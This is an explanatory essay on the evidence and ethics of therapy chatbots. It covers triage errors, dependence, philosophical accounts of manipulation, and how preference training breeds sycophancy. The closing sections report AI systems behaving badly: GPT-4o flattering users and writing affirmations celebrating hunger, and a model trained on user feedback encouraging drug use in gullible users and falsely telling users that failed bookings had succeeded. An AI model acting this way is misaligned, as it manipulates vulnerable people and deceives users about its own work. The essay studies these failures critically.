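All four models scored at least 0.90 for acknowledging the patient's distress in these scenarios, so a test of empathy alone would have missed the problem. The phrase "you are safe" is also a poor indicator of the problem. GPT-OSS hardly ever used the phrase and did worst, while Sonnet used it in a third of its replies and did best. Whether a reply pulls the patient out of the memory seems to matter more.

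Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards models for calming people and pointing them to help. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not compare any model with a version that lacked such training. A second test, in which the models helped simulated patients question unhelpful thoughts, also complicates their explanation. Some of the patients mentioned wanting to hurt themselves. Qwen and Gemini carried on with the exercise and scored 0.95 overall. Sonnet, the best model in the exposure test, fell to 0.84, largely because it often added a check on the patient's safety. The researchers count this as interference, but a good therapist might well ask about self-harm at that point.

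The scores are uncertain because no human clinician rated the replies and the AI judges often disagreed. On suitability for the therapy, one judge gave an average of 0.90 and another gave 0.52. The judges' ratings of false reassurance agreed no better than chance, so the study doesn't show how often the models gave it.

A careful carer finds out whether the patient is in danger now or is doing an agreed exercise. If it is an exercise, the carer stays with the patient and lets it continue. A chatbot that cannot tell should ask before reassuring the patient or telling them to call the police.

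### False reassurance that delays medical care

Someone with a dangerous illness needs accurate advice more than comfort. When advice directs a patient to less urgent care than she needs, researchers call it under-triage.

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, a third of which described emergencies. Doctors compared each answer with a standard agreed in advance, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

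| Outcome | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Major safety error, all questions | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

These percentages mean that the chatbots under-triaged four, eight and eleven of the 50 emergencies. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports similar rates of under-triage in answers to questions about depression in old age, with 10% for ChatGPT, 16% for Gemini and 22% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

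Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The service, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. But those 64 responses concerned only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in five of 32. It made no such error in a further 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, which brings the rate across all six conditions down to 17%. The error rate depends heavily on which emergencies researchers include, and the system did worst when the danger lay in how the illness was developing.

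A reassuring detail can outweigh a warning in ChatGPT Health's responses. In the asthma case, it noted that rising carbon dioxide was an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted that sign partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In another case, a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

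In borderline cases, a remark that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor also raised the share of changed recommendations, from 3% to 13%. However, only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the advice that followed such remarks stayed within what doctors considered acceptable.

A tendency to please users does not explain all these errors. ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to minor complaints, so its errors in both directions tended towards the middle of the urgency scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues made it choose one of four levels of urgency. In an ordinary conversation, it might also have told the patient to go to hospital if her breathing got worse.

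These tests also include a far higher proportion of emergencies than a chatbot would normally receive. If 20 of every 1,000 people who ask about their breathing need emergency care, about two of the 1,000 would get dangerous advice at an under-triage rate of 8%, and about four at 22%. How many would be harmed depends on whether they follow the advice and what they would have done without it.

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) proposes that a chatbot acknowledge a person's distress, then assess the risk, and only then reassure or act. The study tested three small mental health models on simulated patients. The models offered crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases when a patient mentioned suicide directly, but all three missed signs that emerged indirectly over several messages.

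A careful carer also tells the patient which changes mean she needs help, and how soon. Doctors call this safety-netting. In the late-life depression study, the best chatbot did this fully in 73% of the relevant cases and the worst in 50%.

Safety-netting can conflict with the treatment of health anxiety, because it gives an anxious patient a list of danger signs to keep checking for. A man who asks about his tight chest for the twelfth time may be seeking reassurance, but he could still be having a heart attack. The carer can ask what has changed since a doctor last examined him. A new symptom needs a new assessment. If nothing has changed, she can remind him of the plan he made with his doctor and decline to assess the symptom again.

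### Dependence and the MIT and OpenAI trial

Even accurate, well-timed support could do harm if people come to rely on it too much. In the best-known test of this, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice).

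People used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for about 28. Those who used it more ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people, and had more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier scores. The links were weak, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 for emotional dependence and no more than 0.05 in absolute value for the other three outcomes.

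The trial does not show that heavy use caused these problems, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but not the amount of use. Someone who goes through a break-up in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and also end the month lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group and the season or something else could explain the drop.

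Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, make the same objection but support it with a poor example. They imagine Jonny, a heavy user whose loneliness falls from 32, the maximum, to 22, and argue that the analysis would count his use as harmful because he is still lonelier than most people. But the analysis adjusts for his starting score. Given the trial's figures, someone who began at 32 would probably end at about 30, so Jonny did much better than expected and would count as evidence for heavy use. Their general point still holds, because adjusting for starting scores cannot account for what happens to people during the month. They also warn that the lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

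For the same amount of use, people assigned a chatbot with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned a text chatbot. But the voices also led people to use the chatbot for longer, up to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time therefore removes part of the voices' effect, and the groups are no longer fully comparable.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger causal evidence about design. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it friendlier and more personal, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

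The friendlier versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by 6 points out of 100. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). People found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. For every 23 people given a friendlier version, about one extra person came to like the AI less while growing more attached to it. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, and the friendliest put some people off.

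These are signs of attachment without benefit, but not of illness. Addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that did include a group without a chatbot. Every day for three weeks, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

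Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as people use it more, and encourage them to see others. Encouraging contact seems sensible, but distance could backfire. In their own trial, heavy users of a neutral voice socialized less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. In the British trial, 16% of people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

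Carers can stay warm while planning for the patient to need them less. The woman on the social anxiety course might at first write to the chatbot before every meeting, then only afterwards, and then once a week. If she still can't speak up without its encouragement after ten weeks, the chatbot has become part of how she avoids facing meetings alone.

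## When the use of expectation becomes manipulation

A patient can get better and still object to how she was helped. Suppose the woman on the social anxiety course speaks up in a meeting because a chatbot told her that nine in ten people like her recover. Later she learns that the true figure is about half. She is less anxious, so it is hard to say that the chatbot harmed her, but she may well feel that it manipulated her. Whether it did depends on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers disagree about.

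Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is neither rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons she can weigh for herself, nor coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups, which describe it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Even the leading theory is hard to identify. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls hidden influence the most influential view, while *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives that description to trickery.

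### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends parade martinis in front of him, he knows what they are doing and can resist, so they have not manipulated him. Other friends know that he worries about his weight, and post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. If he then decides not to drink, they have manipulated him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink.

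This definition allows some deliberate use of expectancy, even though few patients know how a confident tone affects their symptoms. Susser and colleagues argue that smokers don't need to know the psychology behind graphic warnings on cigarette packets, as long as they can guess correctly why the pictures are there. If the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print them, the influence would be hidden. Similarly, a patient can guess that a carer sounds encouraging to help her keep going. The encouragement becomes hidden influence if it has a purpose she wouldn't guess, such as keeping her subscribed.

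A case from medicine suggests that manipulation can also happen in the open. The ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Faden and her colleagues call this manipulation, even though the doctor has hidden nothing. Susser and colleagues discuss similar cases and say that pressure nobody could resist is coercion, while someone who gives in to weaker pressure has simply acted on a bad reason. Their view is consistent, but it overlooks how much a sick person may depend on her doctor's goodwill.

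Susser and colleagues also hold that only intentional influence is manipulation, so a chatbot cannot itself manipulate anyone if it has no intentions. But they define "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Secretly designing a therapy chatbot to keep people talking would be such a practice, whether or not the chatbot has intentions. They worry most about influence that targets a particular person's weaknesses, which patients disclose to a therapy chatbot.

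### Misplaced hope

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's lever away from the setting they themselves think is right.

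According to Noggle, hope is appropriate when someone wants something and believes that it is true or likely, and ideally that belief is correct. A carer who thinks that half her patients recover, but tells them that nine in ten do, is trying to give them more hope than she thinks they should have. This is manipulative even if she means well and the patients improve. A carer who uses warmth to lift a patient out of unjustified despair is not being manipulative, because she is bringing the patient's hope closer to the level it should be. Noggle allows such help to work by means other than argument. This suits the treatment of anxiety, which often uses practice rather than reasoning to bring a patient's fear more in line with the real danger.

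The weakness of this account is that it excuses sincere people who don't check their facts. A healer might honestly believe that his breathing exercise cures nearly everyone with depression, and say so to desperate patients without ever following them up. On Noggle's account he isn't a manipulator, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't a liar. Noggle accepts this and says we can criticize such people on other grounds. The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a lower bar for manipulation. She thinks it is enough that someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about the means.

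*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a case that Noggle's account leaves out for a different reason. A severely depressed patient can't bring herself to make a decision that fits her own considered judgements. Her doctor words the options so that a common bias in how people react to numbers leads her to make that decision. Noggle would not call this manipulation, because the doctor is moving her towards what he thinks is right. Gorin does call it manipulation, although he thinks the doctor does nothing wrong.

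Noggle's account is difficult to apply to a language model because the account depends on what the influencer believes. The same model may state a recovery rate of 50% in one conversation and 90% in another, so it may have no settled belief to compare with what it says. One solution is to compare what it says with the evidence available to its developer. By that test, the careless healer would also be a manipulator, which seems right.

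### Bypassing reason

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken strictly, this covers little except things like subliminal messages and hypnosis as films portray it. It leaves out giving a patient a false recovery rate, because the patient can still reason from it perfectly well. If the idea is widened to include any influence that works without giving reasons, it covers too much, including most of a good bedside manner. A nurse who holds a frightened child's hand before an injection calms him without giving him any reasons, and nobody would say that she manipulated him.

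A more plausible version is that manipulation makes a person reason worse. Gorin's example is a doctor whose 90-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to give her. He could tell her that 90% of patients survive it, but instead he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10% do not. This leads her to decide that the treatment is too risky, even though her own values supported having it, and she "refuses" it, still on good terms with him.

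But Gorin thinks that even good reasons can be part of manipulation. Suppose someone gives you sound advice for two months so that you will trust him when he tells you an enormous lie, but he has to leave the country before he can tell it. Similarly, a therapy chatbot might give a lonely man two months of excellent advice so that he will believe it when it recommends a worthless supplement. If the company goes bankrupt first, he will have heard only good advice. Gorin would say the man was still manipulated, while others might say only that someone was preparing to manipulate him. Either way, checking the chatbot's replies one at a time won't reveal the plan.

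This account needs fewer assumptions about a machine's mind than the earlier ones, at least if we ask only what happens to the patient's reasoning. Researchers could test whether patients make different choices when a chatbot words the same facts differently, though they could not detect a long-term plan by the chatbot that way.

### Whose interests the influence serves

The bioethicist Anne Barnhill defines manipulation much as Noggle does, but she also considers the person's own interests. In her view, a manipulator makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in that person's self-interest, or probably not in the particular case. This explains why a chatbot that plays on loneliness to sell subscriptions seems worse than one that overpraises a shy patient's first attempt at small talk.

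People can also manipulate someone for her own good. Suppose a patient wants to give up a treatment that is working, and her therapist falsely tells her that her daughter cried at the news. The patient continues out of guilt and recovers. Barnhill can still call this manipulation, because guilt about something that never happened is not typically good for people. But then the verdict depends more on the falsehood than on the patient's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Massimo Renzo, for instance, argues that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal still doesn't leave you free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

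Someone can gain from influencing a patient's expectations without manipulating the patient. Therapists earn a living by encouraging people, and a company that is paid only when patients recover has a good reason to encourage them honestly.

Disputed intentions matter less here because we can look at who benefits from a pattern of replies. If a chatbot becomes more affectionate whenever a user is about to cancel, the company probably gains more than the user does. A chatbot that only keeps people talking is harder to judge, since long conversations may reflect useful work or dependence.

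### Manipulation without a clear intention

Software can develop manipulative behavior that nobody planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps whichever increases a target such as purchases. The algorithm could settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Some philosophers say this is manipulation only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk would call it manipulation if the system influences people without regard for whether it shows them good reasons.

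*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) proposes a definition of intent that does not require a mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One possible sign of intent is that the system adapts to keep its influence. For example, if a chatbot makes a user feel guilty about leaving, then switches to flattery and later to warnings about relapse when guilt stops working, it seems to be pursuing a goal. A chatbot that repeats the same sentence to everyone may just be copying a phrase from its training data.

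*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that lawyers could attribute an intention to an AI based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. The last of these resembles negligence and seems the most useful for patients. Under that approach, a developer who learns from the records that a chatbot exaggerates recovery rates, and doesn't fix it, can't use the chatbot's lack of intent as an excuse.

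Researchers can also study manipulation without settling what a model intends. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to decide for herself, from outcome harm, such as a bad decision. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or make things up. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

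In Akbulut and colleagues' study, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed, so counting suspicious phrases cannot replace measuring effects. Their measure of effects is not enough to identify manipulation either, because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. If a therapy chatbot makes its users more hopeful, we still need to know whether that hope is justified.

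### A forecast that changes what happens

Hope is a difficult case because it can help to bring about what people hope for. Suppose a clinic tells its patients that a share p of them will recover. They believe it, and the share who actually recover is

share who recover = 0.40 + 0.20 × p

| Patients are told | Share who recover | Is the forecast true? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | No, too low |
| 50% | 50% | Yes |
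| 58% | 51.6% | No, too high |
| 90% | 58% | No, much too high |

A forecast p is true if it equals the share who recover, which is 0.40 + 0.20p. Solving p = 0.40 + 0.20p gives p = 0.50, so only a forecast of 50% comes true. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) calls this kind of model "drift", because the recovery rate starts from a baseline and moves part of the way towards the forecast. Here the baseline is 50% and the rate moves a fifth of the way.

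If 100 patients expect that only 10% of them will recover, and this guess affects them as much as a forecast would, 42 recover. If the clinic convinces them that the true rate is 50%, 50 recover, eight more than before. Falsely telling them that 90% will recover would help another eight, but the other 42 would not recover after being told that only about ten wouldn't. Some of them may blame themselves or give up on treatment. The clinic also couldn't say that its confidence made the forecast come true, because the lie raised recovery by only eight points, to 58%, which is 32 points short of the forecast.

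If the clinic admitted the exaggeration and switched to 58%, that figure would also be too high, because only 51.6% of patients would then recover. The clinic can truthfully say that about half of its patients recover, and that people who expect to recover do slightly better.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, who asked in 1954 when a public prediction that affects events can still be right. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 1, a forecast is true wherever the curve of results meets the diagonal. The curve begins on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere unless it jumps. If results always change less than the forecast does, the curve meets the diagonal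 only once, but a steeper curve can meet it several times.

Suppose patients who are told their chance of recovery is below 40% skip their exercises, and 30% of them recover. Those who are told it is above 60% do all the exercises, and 70% recover. For forecasts between 40% and 60%, the recovery rate rises steadily from 30% to 70%. A forecast of 30%, 50% or 70% would then be accurate. The 50% forecast is unstable, since raising it to 55% would raise the recovery rate to 60%. Expectancy effects are probably too weak for this in most illnesses, but it could happen where recovery depends on whether people keep doing something difficult.

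When a forecast affects how many patients recover, more than one forecast could come true, so a carer can't choose between them on accuracy alone. A therapist could tell patients that 70% will recover, and an insurer that wants fewer people to take an expensive course of treatment could tell them 30%. Either could be right, but fewer patients would recover if they were given the insurer's forecast. The therapist's choice is better because the patients want to recover.

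Telling a patient "you have a 70% chance of recovery" is incomplete, because it sounds as if her chance doesn't depend on what she thinks or does. It would be more honest to say that about 70% of people recover when they expect the treatment to work and do the exercises, and about 30% when they expect little and skip them. She can still be hopeful after hearing this, because the better result is open to her. If she is choosing between treatments, she needs to hear it before she decides. But this explanation doesn't suit a patient who is too depressed to do the exercises, because she doesn't have a 70% chance and may conclude that her illness is her own fault.

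Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy does not guarantee honesty. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when forecasts affect events, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not one that comes true. Suppose the recovery rate is 0.60 + 0.20p, so that the only true forecast is 75%. A common scoring method takes the gap between the forecast and each patient's result (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise), squares it and averages the squares. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 75% scores 0.188, and a forecast of 83% scores 0.183, although only 77% of patients then recover. The exaggeration makes recovery more common and therefore easier to predict. (In the clinic's case, the true forecast of 50% does get the best score.)

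### "I understand how you feel"

A forecast can be checked against results, but many comforting phrases are claims about the speaker. "I understand how you feel" might mean that the chatbot has correctly identified the patient's emotion, which language models often do, but it might also mean that the chatbot has felt something similar or cares about her. Nobody knows whether language models feel anything, so developers have no good grounds for making them claim to. Readers seem to take such claims seriously, since in the experiments described earlier, labeling replies as AI-written did the most harm to those that emphasized shared feelings.

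Such phrases can be defended as politeness unless a patient clearly takes them literally. A receptionist who writes "I'm sorry to hear that" may feel no sorrow, and nobody accuses her of lying. Many users probably read a chatbot's sympathy in the same way. But a patient who takes it literally might keep using a chatbot that isn't helping because she doesn't want to hurt its feelings. On Noggle's account, a developer who encouraged this guilt while thinking it groundless would be manipulating her.

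The defence also fails if she asks, "Do you really care about me?" A truthful answer might be that she is talking to an AI, that nobody knows whether it feels anything, and that it won't notice if she stops writing. Answering "I feel nothing at all" would also claim more than anyone knows.

The chatbot can usually avoid the problem by talking about her instead of itself. If it says, "You prepared for days and then nobody let you finish," it shows that it has followed what happened without claiming any feelings. This may comfort some people less than an expression of sympathy would, but any comfort it gives does not depend on a false belief about the chatbot.

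### Koko and hidden identity

Letting a patient think that a person is writing to her is a more basic deception. Blease points out that this is the old problem of deceptive placebos, except that the deception is about who is providing the care rather than what is in the pill.

The best-known case involves Koko, an online service where people give each other emotional support. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that in October 2022, Koko let its volunteers generate replies with GPT-3, which they could edit, send or reject. The test produced about 30,000 messages for about 4,000 people. In January 2023, Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, tweeted that users had rated these messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times had halved to well under a minute. He added, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine,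 it didn't work."

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had tricked vulnerable people and told them afterwards. Morris told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said that Koko explained the AI's role when users signed up, and that each message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Blease writes that Koko used ChatGPT and misled users into believing that people had written the replies. The claim about ChatGPT must be wrong, because OpenAI did not release it until the end of November 2022. The claim that Koko misled users conflicts with Morris's account, though he has an obvious interest in defending the company.

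If Morris is right, people often cite Koko for the opposite of what it shows, because users preferred the AI-assisted messages even though they carried a notice, and the staff were the ones who found them hollow. This is weak evidence, because Morris reported the ratings himself and users may not have read the notice. The notice's phrase "in collaboration with" doesn't tell a reader how much a human contributed. Someone who gets a long, kind message may assume another person spent time on it, when a volunteer might have glanced at it and pressed send.

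Telling users about the AI also does not amount to getting their consent to an experiment. Koko did not have an ethics board review the test. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* quotes the bioethicist Art Caplan, who said it was unclear whether users had consented and that the test was "highly unethical" if they had not. The patients in the Stockholm trial, by contrast, had all agreed beforehand that they might be deceived.

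People who know that a chatbot is an AI can still have false beliefs about its identity. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) tested five of the most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI, where users can create characters for others to talk to. These job titles suggest training, supervision and someone to complain to, but a character created by another user may have none of these.

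### The law

In the European Union, the AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques or exploits people's vulnerabilities. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, so telling patients an exaggerated recovery rate would probably be legal under it if this helped most of them. According to the law's preamble, the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards. A separate article, originally due to take effect in August 2026, requires providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. In the United States the rules vary by state, and later amendments or federal law could change those passed in 2025. That year, Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional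 conducts it, and Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. New York required AI companions to repeat such a notice at least every three hours during continuing use, and California required one wherever a reasonable person might otherwise think they were talking to a human.

### Five tests for a reply

None of the accounts covers every case, but each suggests something to check before a chatbot sends a hopeful or comforting reply.

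1. Is it true, including what it implies? This comes from Noggle's concern with false beliefs and misplaced emotions.
2. Could the chatbot explain how and why the reply is meant to influence the patient without losing the effect? Hidden influence fails this test.
3. Would the patient endorse it on reflection? This keeps what is plausible in the idea of bypassing reason, since people are usually glad of a calming voice but resent someone exploiting their biases.
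4. Whose goal does it serve? This follows from Barnhill's concern with self-interest.
5. Can the patient easily refuse or leave? This covers open pressure, which the account based on hidden influence misses.

The table applies the tests to five replies. The first four are to the woman on the social anxiety course, and we assume that about half the people who take it recover. The fifth is to the man with OCD who fears catching HIV from a door handle. While he was calm, he asked the chatbot to stop answering when he asks whether this could happen.

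| Reply | True? | Survives disclosure? | Endorsed on reflection? | Whose goal? | Easy to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About half the people who take this course recover, and you've already done a hard exercise." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hers | Yes |
| "Nine in ten people like you recover." | No | No | Disputed | Hers | Yes |
| "I understand how you feel, and I'm proud of you." | Unclear | Partly | Depends on the person | Probably hers | Yes |
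| "People who write to me daily improve twice as much. Your free trial ends tonight." | Literally | Probably not | Unlikely | Mostly the company's | Less easy |
| "You asked me not to answer that again, so I won't. The doubt usually fades." | Yes | Yes | Yes, though not at that moment | His | Yes |

The chatbot's "nine in ten" forecast is hard to judge because the lie serves the patient's own goal. The clinic should not ask only patients who recovered, because they may say they are glad the chatbot lied. A fairer test is whether the patient would agree, before she knows how her treatment will turn out, to hear exaggerated forecasts. Some people would agree, but they would then have reason to discount every forecast they heard, and much of the benefit would disappear.

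A defender could reply that eight extra recoveries in every 100 patients would mean 80,000 among a million users. Many philosophers accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong of manipulation, especially if there is no better way to achieve it. But people would soon discover a lie told to so many patients, and patients might then stop believing the true forecast too, including the pessimists it could have helped. Truth should therefore come before the patient's goal when the two conflict over something as important as her chance of recovery.

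A chatbot telling a user "I'm proud of you" is less serious. If the user knows she is talking to software and enjoys the phrase anyway, the chatbot has hardly deceived her. But "That took courage, given how your last meeting went" would encourage her without the doubtful claim that the chatbot feels pride, so there is little reason to risk the first phrase.

The free-trial message shows how a true statement can mislead. People who write every day may improve more because they were already more motivated, or because people who feel worse stop writing. The message implies that writing daily causes the improvement, and the deadline discourages her from thinking about whether it does. If the company had randomly assigned people to write daily and found that this doubled their improvement, the same words would be useful information. She would still need a simple way to cancel and to keep a copy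 of her exercises.

In the case of the man with OCD, the tests give different results because he wants different things at different times. When he feels the compulsion, he wants an answer more than anything. But he asked the chatbot to refuse when he was calm, with this situation in mind, so refusing helps him carry out his own decision. The agreement does not cover a new risk, such as an injury from a used needle, which needs a proper medical answer. He must also be able to end the agreement, perhaps by confirming the next day that he still wants to. A shorter delay would let the compulsion undo his decision, but if he could never end the agreement, his own request would be used to pressure him. He can still ask another chatbot in the meantime, and preventing that would require more control over him than he agreed to.

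## What models learn when they are trained to please

A chatbot may tell the woman on the social anxiety course that nine in ten people like her recover, even if no developer wanted it to exaggerate. Most developers train their models partly on people's ratings of replies, a method called preference training. If people rate exaggerated replies more highly than accurate ones, the model can learn to exaggerate.

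### From people's choices to a reward signal

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate examples of good replies. For preference training, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the scoring model, which gives each reply a number. They adjust the scoring model until its numbers fit the choices, usually with this formula:

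chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose the raters see two replies to the woman, one saying that about half of patients recover and the other saying that nine in ten do. If 60% of raters prefer the second, the scoring model will give that exaggerated reply a score about 0.4 higher.

In the last step, the language model writes replies, the scoring model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score is the reward signal. Developers usually subtract a penalty if the model drifts far from its original behaviour. If the original model would have written both replies equally often, and training reaches the best trade-off between score and penalty, the result is

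odds of the exaggerated reply = (60 ÷ 40)^(1 ÷ weight of the penalty)

With a weight of 1, the model exaggerates 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer exaggeration. With a weight of 0.1, the odds of exaggeration are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model exaggerates 98% of the time. Real training is more complicated, but it can turn a mild preference among raters into nearly constant behavior in the model.

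Raters may well prefer the exaggeration because they judge a reply right after reading it. "Nine in ten" sounds kinder then, and the disappointment comes ten weeks later, after the ratings have been collected. A paid rater never takes the course and may not know the true recovery rate. Ratings also partly reflect what people expected of a model, as the experiments with oversold chatbots showed. But preference training can also favour accuracy. If raters checked the facts and 55% preferred the accurate reply, the same training with a weight of 0.1 would produce that reply 88% of the time.

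*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarizes early studies of sycophancy, or flattery, in language models. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and found some evidence that preference training contributes to this. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that preference training can also lead models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. It remained unclear how much sycophancy came from preference training and how much from the text that models had learned to predict.

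### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

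OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. If they make up 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by the same margin, so a small change in weights can reverse what the model learns.

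Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began restoring the old version on April 28. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

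OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company gives no results for the same update without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much that signal contributed. The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured whether people liked the replies at the time, which the thumbs signal also rewarded.

### Manipulating the people who are easiest to sway

Williams and colleagues had already used simulated users to test how training on user ratings could change a model. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that had been through safety training and rarely gave harmful advice. In each round, the model replied to simulated users, and another language model predicted whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs-up.

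In the therapy-like chats, users described a temptation such as drugs, theft or violence, and praised the model if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them and even advising them how to do it. In another set of chats, the model's tool for booking travel failed. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and gave bad ratings when they were told about it.

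A model will obviously learn to encourage drug use if every user rewards it for doing so. More worryingly, when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The background descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% came across as independent and rewarded good advice.

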